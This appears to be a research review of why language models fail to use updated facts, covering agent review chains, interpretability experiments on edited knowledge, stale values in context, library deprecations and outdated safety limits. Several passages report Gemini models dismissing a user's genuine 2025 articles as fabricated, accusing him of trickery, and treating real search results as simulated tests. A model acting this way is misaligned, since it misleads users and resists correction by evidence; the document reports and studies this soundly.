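The error score fell by 0.072 on average at each handover between agents, a cut of roughly a sixth to a fifth each time. Of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues followed from agent to agent, 35% were right after the next agent revised them, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed as wrong as before and 7% got worse. The next agent deleted 11%. In 4% of cases it spoiled or removed a true claim, which may explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains while the error score improved.

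The main runs can't separate the effect of reviewing from that of which model wrote last. The average scores by model exactly match the average scores by position, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, three-agent chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so reviewing seems to help, but around half of the improvement in the main result may come from the way LLaMA writes.

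The design also includes runs with planted errors, but the paper gives no separate results for them, so the figures describe errors that the agents made unprompted. None of the ten topics depended on a recent change. Three models trained before a change would share the old value, so the amplification factor for that error would be about 1. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single model with retrieved documents had the highest factual accuracy, above every chain of agents that lacked retrieved documents.

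### Errors that tools expose

Agents that use tools receive information from outside their weights, so they may catch an outdated fact that rereading would not reveal. This helps more when the error causes a visible failure. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return, with ten test cases for each kind of fault. On average, five agent set-ups each handled between 8.6 and 10 of the ten cases when a tool failed to run properly, but between 4.2 and 5.2 when the tool ran normally and returned bad data.

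Only some missed updates produce an error message. An agent that runs code calling a function that no longer exists will see an error, but a letter addressed to the wrong prime minister raises none. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction. It includes stale context among the detectable faults it plants, and tests plausible but wrong outputs separately because they raise no ordinary error.

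Whether an agent could have recovered from a planted error also depends on what it saw afterwards. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true state in time, reveal it only after the error has had its effect, or never reveal it. Suppose two agents send the same invitation to Keir Starmer at 10 Downing Street. If one had opened a page naming Burnham as prime minister before sending the letter, it failed to apply the update. If the other opened that page only afterwards, or never, its failure isn't evidence of how well it corrects itself, because it didn't have the information it needed in time.

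## Experiments that look inside the model for the new fact

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never had the current value, lost it partway through, or had it but used the old one. In open models, researchers can tell these cases apart by recording the numbers the model computes and changing them during the calculation.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (often thousands) that encodes what the model has computed at that point in the text. The model picks its next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Attention moves information between tokens. In each of many parallel units called heads, a token assigns itself and the tokens before it weights that add up to 1, and takes more information from the tokens with larger weights.

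To check whether a hidden state contains a value, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the value from the state alone. If the probe succeeds on new text, the state contains the value, though the model may not be using it. Researchers can also add up the attention that goes to the old value and to the current one. Neither method shows what caused an answer, so researchers also use patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and lets the model finish. If the answer changes, the copied state affected it.

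### The model says the new value and looks up the old one

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used patching to study the failure that Balesni and colleagues named the two-hop curse. Shi fine-tuned three open models on invented facts from MQuAKE, one edit at a time, and asked them questions to answer without written reasoning. The models recited the new facts 97% to 100% of the time.

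The models used a new fact better when it came last in the chain of facts needed to answer a question. Suppose the new fact is that gelato comes from Portugal. If a question identifies gelato through some other fact and then asks for its country, the answer is "Portugal", the word that training has just taught the model to produce. Qwen2.5-7B got at least 81% of such questions right. If the question asks for the capital of the country that gelato comes from, Portugal is only an intermediate step, and accuracy fell to 30%. Most two-hop cases in the standard test are of the easier kind (241 of the 300 that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B), so the overall score was 71% despite the low accuracy on the harder kind.

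The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 213 questions where the new value is the bridge. The last column measures side effects as the share of facts about other subjects (such as where other foods come from) that Qwen2.5-7B got right both before and after the edit. LEGIBLE is Shi's method.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Other subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
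| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| *CaKE* | 27 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 |

The first row is the fair measure because it accounts for the compositionality gap by including only chains that the models completed correctly with the original facts. After plain fine-tuning, the models completed 35% to 37% of these chains correctly. Models that could recite the new fact therefore still got nearly two thirds of these questions wrong, which is a direct estimate of transmission.

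Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. When asked for the capital of gelato's country, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Rome", which is correct for the old value, Italy, and looks plausible. After an update that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as her country's official language. Between 25% and 56% of the errors after fine-tuning or *CaKE* were of this second kind, where the model gives the new value itself instead of the answer. He et al. saw the same kind of error after ROME edits.

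### Where the second step picks up the bridge

Shi next asked where in the model the second lookup gets its subject. For a question about "the country that gelato comes from", Shi replaced the hidden state at the last token of that phrase with the one the unedited model computes for "Italy" in the neutral sentence "This is about Italy". In Qwen2.5-7B, making the swap at any layer from 2 to 10 improved accuracy. Across the three models, accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. All these figures are low because Shi had not removed questions whose second fact the model didn't know. Swaps in the late layers had no effect.

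To find where the window ends, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a chosen layer onwards. Qwen2.5-7B kept 86% of its correct answers when the block started at layer 22 and 99% when it started at layer 24. Information from the bridge therefore reaches later tokens from the early-to-middle layers up to about layer 24, a span Shi calls the reading window.

Inside this window, the fine-tuned models mostly still represented the old bridge entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% after it. *CaKE* did no better (37%), despite its promising Eddie Mathews example, but AlphaEdit reached 71%.

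Replacing that one state repaired much of the damage. Shi put the unedited model's state for the new entity into the bridge at a single layer of the window and changed nothing else. On one phrasing of the 213 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%, and the other two models reached 35–51%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. Putting the old entity back into models trained with LEGIBLE cut their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

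So the model still had the second fact and the ability to look it up. This diagnosis differs from the one behind *CaKE* and Gao and colleagues' method, which both give the model practice at multi-step questions.

### Training the bridge directly

LEGIBLE adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

loss = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "gelato's country of origin", taken at the last layer of the reading window, and e is the original model's state for "Portugal" at the same layer. Minimising L_read makes h more like e. L_keep penalises any change in the hidden state for the same phrase with three other subjects, and Shi set its weight, w, to 3. The training includes no multi-step questions.

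Surprisingly, the trained models did better on chains with a new fact than the unedited models did on chains of old ones. Lenient marking might explain this, since it accepted the right name anywhere in a short output to either of two phrasings. Under a stricter rule LEGIBLE fell to 45–53%, but the unedited models fell further, to 30–37%. Shi attributes the gap to models storing many of their original facts in the same unhelpful form. When Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already had right, adding no information, the model's accuracy on follow-up questions with second steps that the training had not covered rose from 75% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

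The bridge's training target strongly affects accuracy. Shi changed only this target in LEGIBLE, using the vector that makes the model say "Portugal" instead of the model's state after processing the name. Accuracy was 22–23%, below plain fine-tuning. Across 18 training methods and settings on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy correlated at r = 0.95 with the share of the window in which the bridge resembled the new entity.

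AlphaEdit fits this pattern without targeting the bridge, but it has the opposite weakness. Models edited with it answered only 2% to 12% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the second step of the chain. He and colleagues found the same order effect with ROME. This effect probably explains much of the gap between AlphaEdit's respectable scores here and the very low scores Gao and colleagues recorded on mixed questions.

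LEGIBLE isn't ready to maintain a company's records either. It left a third of Qwen2.5-7B's facts about other subjects wrong, and more than half of Llama's. In the main tests, Shi also started each edit from a fresh copy of the model. On Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, which adds 20 facts at once, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge.

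### Why training stops too soon

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why fine-tuned models can recite a new fact but often fail to use it. They fine-tuned six small open models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, almost none of which the models already knew, and then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B recited 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered 12.4% of the combined questions correctly, or 39.0% when it wrote out its reasoning.

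They then copied the hidden state of the question's subject from one layer to another within the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy reached 50.4%, and across all six models and both databases it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. These figures are upper limits because they chose the layers based on the results. Copying the state of an unrelated fact raised accuracy only to 19.4%, so most of the gain came from the fact itself. The copies that helped went from early and late layers to the middle ones.

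Dai and colleagues repeated the scan after each round of training and saw facts spread through the layers. A fact first became usable in a few places, and further training widened them. But once the model recites a fact correctly, the training error is close to zero, so more training does little to spread the fact further. By that point, some facts had reached the layers that chained questions use, while others had stalled before reaching them.

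Dai and colleagues' method trains the middle layers to resemble the later ones. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about a fifth for two Llama models. Shi tested the same method on MQuAKE, where it did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three models (23%, 11% and 25%). One difference is that MQuAKE's facts replace old ones, while nearly all of Dai and colleagues' facts were new to the models, so the method may work better for adding facts than for changing them.

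### When both values are in the text

A fact revised in the context raises a different problem, since the model doesn't have to store anything. *When Context Changes*, by Guo, Fang and colleagues, introduces the CICM benchmark for this case. They call it stale binding when a model answers with an earlier value of the right variable, such as the user's previous diet instead of the current one.

The first experiments tested whether the revisions or the length of the text caused the errors. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on lists of up to 80 lines with no reassigned variable. When the list contained eight old values of the variable it was asked about, the model was right 38% to 51% of the time, depending on length. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable.

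The main dataset has 1,200 conversations in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 of them and an old one in 589. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's final hidden state to pick out the current value from 21 candidates. When the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value 3% to 6%. The current value could therefore be recovered from the same state that produced the wrong answer, though a little less clearly than when the model was right.

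The attention results are less uniform. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones, after adjusting for length. Guo and colleagues call this attention drift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured difference was 1.2 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. Five models gave old values more attention in texts with revisions than in matched texts without them, even when they answered correctly.

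Patching gives firmer evidence. For each of 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, the researchers built a matching prompt in which the earlier values belonged to other variables and so didn't compete with the current one. Copying late-layer hidden states from the matching prompt closed 78% of the score gap between the two values, while copying early and middle ones closed none of it. Changing only the old values' keys, the vectors that attention matches against, closed 49%.

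A correction can also work at first and then fail. In the tiny model Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues repaired the key at the update. This fixed 93% of errors when the question came straight after the update, but 9% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between. In 82 of 121 matched failures, the model began to favour the old value only after that later text.

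Some of the errors in the main dataset are defensible, though. Half of the conversations include a late remark such as "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options for my learning style", which a person might take as a change of mind. Rewording the remark to say that the old choice was no longer current raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these conversations from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 80% to 99%. With the new wording, Qwen still gave the old choice a quarter of the time. The probe and attention results come from the original wording, so some of the answers they explain were reasonable.

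### Why several old values can beat one new one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a one-layer model, in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention it receives. Attention turns each value's score s into a weight proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a constant. If the current value's score is higher than that of each of k old values by Δ, the model copies the current value with probability

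1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ/T))

Suppose the current value gets 2.7 times the attention of any single old one (Δ/T = 1). The model then answers correctly 73% of the time against one old value, 40% against four, 25% against eight and 4% against 64, even though the current value's own score never changes. If repeated mentions compete in the same way, a model reading a project file that names Sunak twenty times, Starmer ten times and the current prime minister, Burnham, once would probably name the wrong prime minister.

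The most recent value isn't guaranteed a higher score either. Many models mark position with rotary encoding, in which the match between two tokens rises and falls in waves as the distance between them grows. With a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, a current value one token back gets about six times the weight of an old value five tokens back. If both are five tokens further away, the ratio reverses, though their order is the same. Real models combine many waves and can learn to prefer the latest value, so this example shows only that a higher score isn't guaranteed.

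The effect is mostly absent in models that reason at length. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

### Turning attention back to the current value

If attention determines which value the model gives, shifting attention should change the answer. Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, in selected heads and only at the last token of the prompt. They compared this with placing a reminder of the current value before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 960 conversations.

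| Model | Unchanged | Attention shifted | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |

At least 98% of previously correct answers stayed correct. A cruder version, which shifted attention by the same amount on every prompt, helped Qwen2.5-7B less (38% to 69%) and did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-14B. These results show that attention can control which value the model outputs. They don't offer a practical fix, because a separate program has to find the current value before shifting attention towards it, and that program could answer the question by itself.

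An old value can affect the answer even when the last token doesn't attend to it directly. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports tests of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters on short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the withdrawn statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by between 1.8 and 10, compared with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the withdrawn statement didn't change this effect. The effect disappeared only when the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the statement, so the old value had reached the answer through the text that followed, including the correction.

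Current values depend on their source in the same way. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), blocking later tokens' access to the passage where a dialogue introduced a value cut eight models' accuracy from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other passages of the same length barely changed it. This may be why deleting an old entry worked better than labelling it in the memory experiments, since a labelled value can still influence the answer and a deleted one can't.

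### Long logs and ordinary decisions

CICM tests leading models on its hardest part, logs of operations that rotate parcels among 16 slots. The developers of these models don't let outsiders look inside them. On logs of 2,048 operations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 of 40, and nine of its failures came from hitting the output length limit before giving an answer. Both models got all 40 right from a snapshot of the final state.

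Guo and colleagues count Opus 4.8's 13 wrong answers as old values because each named a parcel that had once been in the slot. But with only 16 parcels and hundreds of moves, nearly every parcel has been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value, whatever the mistake. In one log, Opus 4.8 correctly traced the slot's contents back through 210 moves and then misread a single rotation, which looks more like an arithmetic slip than attention drift.

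Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 logs correctly in a separate set, where each log had 1,024 lines instead of 2,048. On average, the answer depended on a chain of 92 moves. If a single mistake makes the answer wrong, Opus 4.8 made about one mistake per 260 relevant moves, a far higher rate than counting every line in the log would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four pilot logs, but got all four right when the log included a checkpoint, an accurate snapshot before the last 512 operations.

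The errors disappeared when a decision depended on revised requirements but not on a long chain. In 24 scenarios, models booked venues or scheduled sessions after a series of changes to budgets, headcounts and other constraints. Later messages withdrew some of these changes. The models only had to choose the best booking, not state the constraints, so a missed update would have shown up as a downstream error. On 96 prompts with the full history, GPT-5 chose the best action 92 times, Gemini 3.1 Pro 95, DeepSeek V4 Pro 92 and Claude Sonnet 5 88. The rest were answers in the wrong format, failed requests or cut-off responses. No readable answer chose a worse booking, even when 72 of the 96 changes concerned other projects.

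### Does the bridge come before the answer?

The reading window assumes that a model works out the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this as a general rule in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They took MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama-3-8B answered correctly and used Patchscopes, a technique that copies a hidden state into a second prompt so that the model's output describes what the state contains.

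On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama-3-8B, the bridge appeared on average at layer 4.6 (at the subject of the question) and the answer at layer 10.1 (at the last token). On four-hop questions, however, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many things related to the wording, including possible final answers, and that later layers select from them.

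An answer that appears early may not influence the final answer, and an early "English" could be a guess based on a question that asks for a language. In their disturbance tests, the early signal at the last token mattered more than the subject in GPT-J but much less in Llama-3-8B, the stronger model. If a model does use such a shortcut, a correct bridge won't help, because the model can reach the old answer without it.

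Shi found the window in two-hop chains, where Liu and colleagues found no inversion, so the two results are compatible. Nobody has shown that the window holds for longer chains. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite fault in their small models, where the bridge formed correctly by layer 5 of 8 but later layers couldn't use it. Their failures depended on the second fact in the chain, whereas the new fact came first in Shi's questions. One model could have both faults, and they could affect different questions about the same update.

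### One bridge, many answers

In most of these failures, the model didn't use the current value even though it was in the model or the text. The failure also occurs at a point that many questions share. Shi's repair of a single bridge improved answers to follow-up questions that weren't included in the training, which suggests that a bad bridge causes errors across those questions. This is an inference, because Shi didn't measure how strongly errors on the same bridge are correlated.

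It is uncertain how far these results apply to leading models. Nearly all the patching was on open models with between 160 million and 14 billion parameters, and Shi's tests didn't allow written reasoning, which current models normally use. Larger models are better at chaining facts internally. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, models immediately answered questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. But the models had learned those facts in training, and they may be worse at chaining newly taught ones. In Shi's tests, moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy from 54% to 61% on original facts and from 30% to 38% on fine-tuned facts, so the gap narrowed only from 24 points to 23.

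## Cases from models in use: the current year, software libraries and an outage

Few facts affect as many other answers as the current year. A model needs it to work out someone's age, to tell whether an election has already happened, to choose between "was" and "will be", and to put the right date in a search query. An outdated year ought to be the easiest missed update to prevent, because the year changes on a known schedule and a developer can write today's date into the system prompt, as Meta does with Llama 3.

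### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Writing the date into the prompt has less effect than it appears to, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked the model for the year in ten differently worded prompts, and they gave it fragments such as "In 1960 there" or "In 2030 there" to see which verb it put next. "Was" and "were" treat the year as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which the present and future verbs are together more likely than the past ones.

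The stated year and the implied year come from different stages of training. In 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Base models were much worse at stating the year. OLMo2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After training on examples of good responses, it gave 2023, its cutoff year, every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated that training with every year in the examples moved forward by 200, the model stated 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022.

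They then put "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with prompts of this kind stated the target year 94.6% of the time. Its verbs implied the target year for six of the 351 years (1.7%), and the implied year was always between 2019 and 2030. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for some larger models.

| Model | States the target year | Verbs imply the target year |
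|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 53.3 |

These scores probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Most of the target years are decades from any model's cutoff, whereas a model running today has to move forward by only a year or two. An implied year that is off by one also counts as a complete miss. The study tests models on continuing three-word fragments, which people don't do in practice, so it doesn't measure how often a stale implied year causes errors in real work. It does show that one model can hold two values for the same fact, and that correcting one can leave the other unchanged.

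Weight editing also changed the stated year and the year implied by a model's tenses separately. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME to change the year that OLMo2-1B states. The model then stated each of the eight target years, which ranged from 1988 to 2223, but the year implied by its tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing the links between years and tenses with MEMIT moved the implied year to within six years of every target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. This is probably because the model computes the two in different places. In OLMo2-7B, swapping a single direction in the hidden state at the year's last token was enough to change the tense, but the researchers found no such consistent location for the stated year. Asking an updated model what year it is therefore doesn't show whether its tenses have changed.

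A model's answers can also be out of date as of its own training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo2 models for the latest holder of 18 recurring titles, such as host of the Summer Olympics and prime minister of the United Kingdom. The base versions gave the holder as of the 2023 cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an earlier holder for 81%. After instruction training, the models gave the latest holder for 25% of prompts and declined to answer 54%. Declining is useful here because it keeps later steps from building on an outdated answer.

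### When a model rejects the date

The split between the two years also appears in user complaints. On Google's developer forum, the thread *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* quotes the model's comments on a document that cited articles from January and March 2025. The comments include the correct current date, 3 April 2025, but also a question about whether the document takes a future perspective and a recommendation to rewrite events from those two months as possibilities. Following this advice would have introduced errors into a correct document. In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model treated the year on a security camera picture as wrong.

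A better-known case involved Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, tested the model a day early. Its replies repeatedly gave the year as 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, its replies called them fabricated. Karpathy said it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, its replies gave the correct date and included an apology.

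This is more damaging than getting one fact wrong, because the wrong year also blocked updates that would have corrected other facts. Each article Karpathy supplied could have corrected the year, but if it were still 2024, an article from 2025 would have to be a forgery. In the recovery formula, one stale fact lowered c for many others. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens, or whether search worked because the model fetched the evidence itself or because there was more of it.

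Access to a working search tool doesn't always correct a model's outdated assumption about the current year. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, describes using Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When the model was asked about the vice president hosting a talk show, its reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated. It treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

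The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its mistake about the year was mostly hidden from anyone who read only the answers. The extra reasoning still took time and tokens. The mistake is dangerous when treating the present as fiction changes the output. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model concluded in its reasoning that the user wanted a forecast written as news.

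### Where the disbelief comes from

An old training cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because every model has one and not every model reacts this way. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced Gemini's date confusion to the example responses in its later training. They started with Gemini 3 Flash before it had learned from any example responses, and trained copies of it on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the confusion. Only the responses differed between copies. They tested the copies on 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026.

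The copy that learned from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the confusion. The copy that learned from the original Olmo responses did not, and neither did the copies that learned from two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5. All the copies started with the same weights and therefore the same outdated facts, but the examples had taught them different ways to treat a date later than those facts.

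The researchers then looked for the responsible examples. Prompts that mention dates make up roughly 5% to 10% of the set. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause the confusion, and the reverse combination prevented it. Yet deleting the date prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect, perhaps because milder forms of the behaviour in the remaining examples were enough to cause the confusion. So removing bad examples may fail where replacing them with good ones works. A reader's quick comparison also found the problem in Google's open Gemma models, at rates not much above those of Qwen3.5-27B.

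Google's prompting guide offers developers a workaround for models that get the current year wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, it suggests one instruction that gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, and another that tells the model to follow the current date when it writes search queries and ends, "Remember it is 2026 this year." A model that assumes it is 2024 may search for 2024 and get back old pages that seem to confirm its assumption. Google's publication of the workaround suggests that the problem goes beyond a handful of anecdotes, though the guide gives no rate. Any application that still contains the sentence about 2026 on 1 January 2027 will be giving its model an outdated year.

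### Old function calls in new code

Software libraries change more often than governments, and with less publicity. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas made after December 2023. Of these, 45 removed a function or deprecated it (advised developers to stop using it), 128 altered a function's name, arguments or output, and 97 introduced something new. The eleven models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, chosen because their training cutoffs predate the changes.

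Each model had to write a short program that used the updated function, and the researchers ran it with the right version of the library. The percentages in the table are averages over models and types of change.

| Help in the prompt | Programs that used the update at least in part | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6 | 42.6 |
| Description and official documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 |
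| The same, with instructions to reason and to check the code | 95.1 | 73.9 |

With the best set-up, the 2,970 requests produced 1,994 programs that ran, 781 that used the update but failed to run, and 195 that did not use the update. Ashik and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort the failures, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. Of the 195 programs that did not use the update, 16.4% contained only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new calls. Together these make up 56 programs, or 1.9% of all requests. When a model is given a good description of a change and asked directly to use it, it rarely falls back on the old function.

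The largest group of the 195, at 42.1%, ignored the change altogether, though this is hard to distinguish from using an old function. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and gave the new name to a variable. The older function still works, so a program like this can print the right numbers and pass a test that checks only the output.

Models had the most trouble with small changes to familiar functions. With documentation in the prompt, 87% of programs adopted an altered function and 58% of those ran, compared with 95% and 77% for replacements of deprecated functions. The difference is probably partly because many of the replacements were existing functions that the models already knew from training. Among programs that adopted an altered function, documentation sometimes lowered the share that ran, from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama-13B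 and from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini. Adding a final self-check raised CodeLlama-13B's share to 64%.

Most of the failures came after the model had found the right function. Among the 781 programs that used the update but failed, 26.6% passed the wrong arguments and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have. But 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors. Models also make mistakes with functions they know well, and the study had no control group of unchanged functions, so it is unclear how many of the argument errors the change caused. TRACK's code questions also suggest that most failures come after the model has the right function, because listing the required functions barely raised the number of working programs.

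The Python interpreter catches some of these errors. A call to a removed function, or one with an argument that doesn't exist, stops the program with an error message, and an agent that can run its own code can then try to fix it. Ashik and colleagues didn't pass error messages back to the models, so their figures don't include such repairs. Other errors don't stop the program, so somebody has to notice them. A deprecated function usually keeps working, with a warning at most, and a function whose default setting has changed can return a different number without any warning.

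Earlier studies, which didn't tell the models what had changed, found much more use of old functions. Ashik and colleagues cite work by Chong Wang and others that found deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries, with GPT-3.5 at 37.4%. The tests were built around 145 functions with newer replacements, so these rates don't describe everyday code, where many programs never use a deprecated function. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five completions of the same code. One used PyTorch's outdated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three solved the problem with other functions, so the stale fact didn't come up in those three.

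Liu and colleagues also trained three small models to stop producing deprecated functions. This was considerably harder for functions deprecated after a model's cutoff than for those deprecated before it, probably because the training text contained only the old usage. A simpler fix scans the output for an old function, deletes it and everything after it, inserts the new name and lets the model continue. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* that this corrects only the name. If the new function takes different arguments, the model can still write the old ones after the new name.

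### Safety advice based on an old limit

Models can also give outdated medical guidance, and no interpreter raises an error when they do. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model gave guidance based on higher thresholds from US workplace rules. It didn't mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its biological limit in February 2024, or that its knowledge might be out of date. *LLMLagBench* places the model's likely training cutoff in October 2023, so its training data probably didn't include the new limit.

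The example is weaker than it looks because the question, as Pęzik and colleagues describe it, doesn't specify a country. If the factory is American, the US thresholds apply, and the better criticism is that the model didn't ask where the workers were. If the factory is European, the model clearly missed an update, and the error is downstream because the question is about what to do about a worker, not what the limit is.

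An outdated limit like this affects the advice for every worker someone asks about, but the advice is wrong only for workers between the old and new limits. If the old limit is 40 and the new one is 15, a worker at 10 needs no intervention under either, and a worker at 50 needs it under both. A doctor who spot-checks the advice on the most severe cases would find it correct and could miss the errors for workers between 15 and 40, whom the new limit was meant to protect.

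Many models now decline to answer when they lack recent knowledge, but this depends on how the user phrases the question. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events and told them to admit when they didn't know. On questions about events after a model's last drop in accuracy, which marks the end of its knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. A question about a recent news event gives a model reason to decline, but nothing in a question about a worker's blood test suggests that the answer has changed, and Llama answered it without expressing doubt.

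Models are also unreliable at reporting their own knowledge cutoffs. Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before its accuracy fell. A model that relies on such an early date to decide when to search will look up some things needlessly, which is tolerable. A date that is too late would let outdated advice through. The lead example shows that this can happen with health advice, but a single question can't show how often, and the researchers caught that error only because they already knew the new limit.

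### An outdated wiki at Amazon

According to Amazon, its shopping site had a failure in March 2026 partly because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. It published this account to rebut reporting by the Financial Times, and the two companies disagree about how large a part AI played. Roytburg's Fortune article, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), summarizes the reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC.

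| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that involved AI | A draft internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern since the third quarter; someone deleted the reference before the meeting | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
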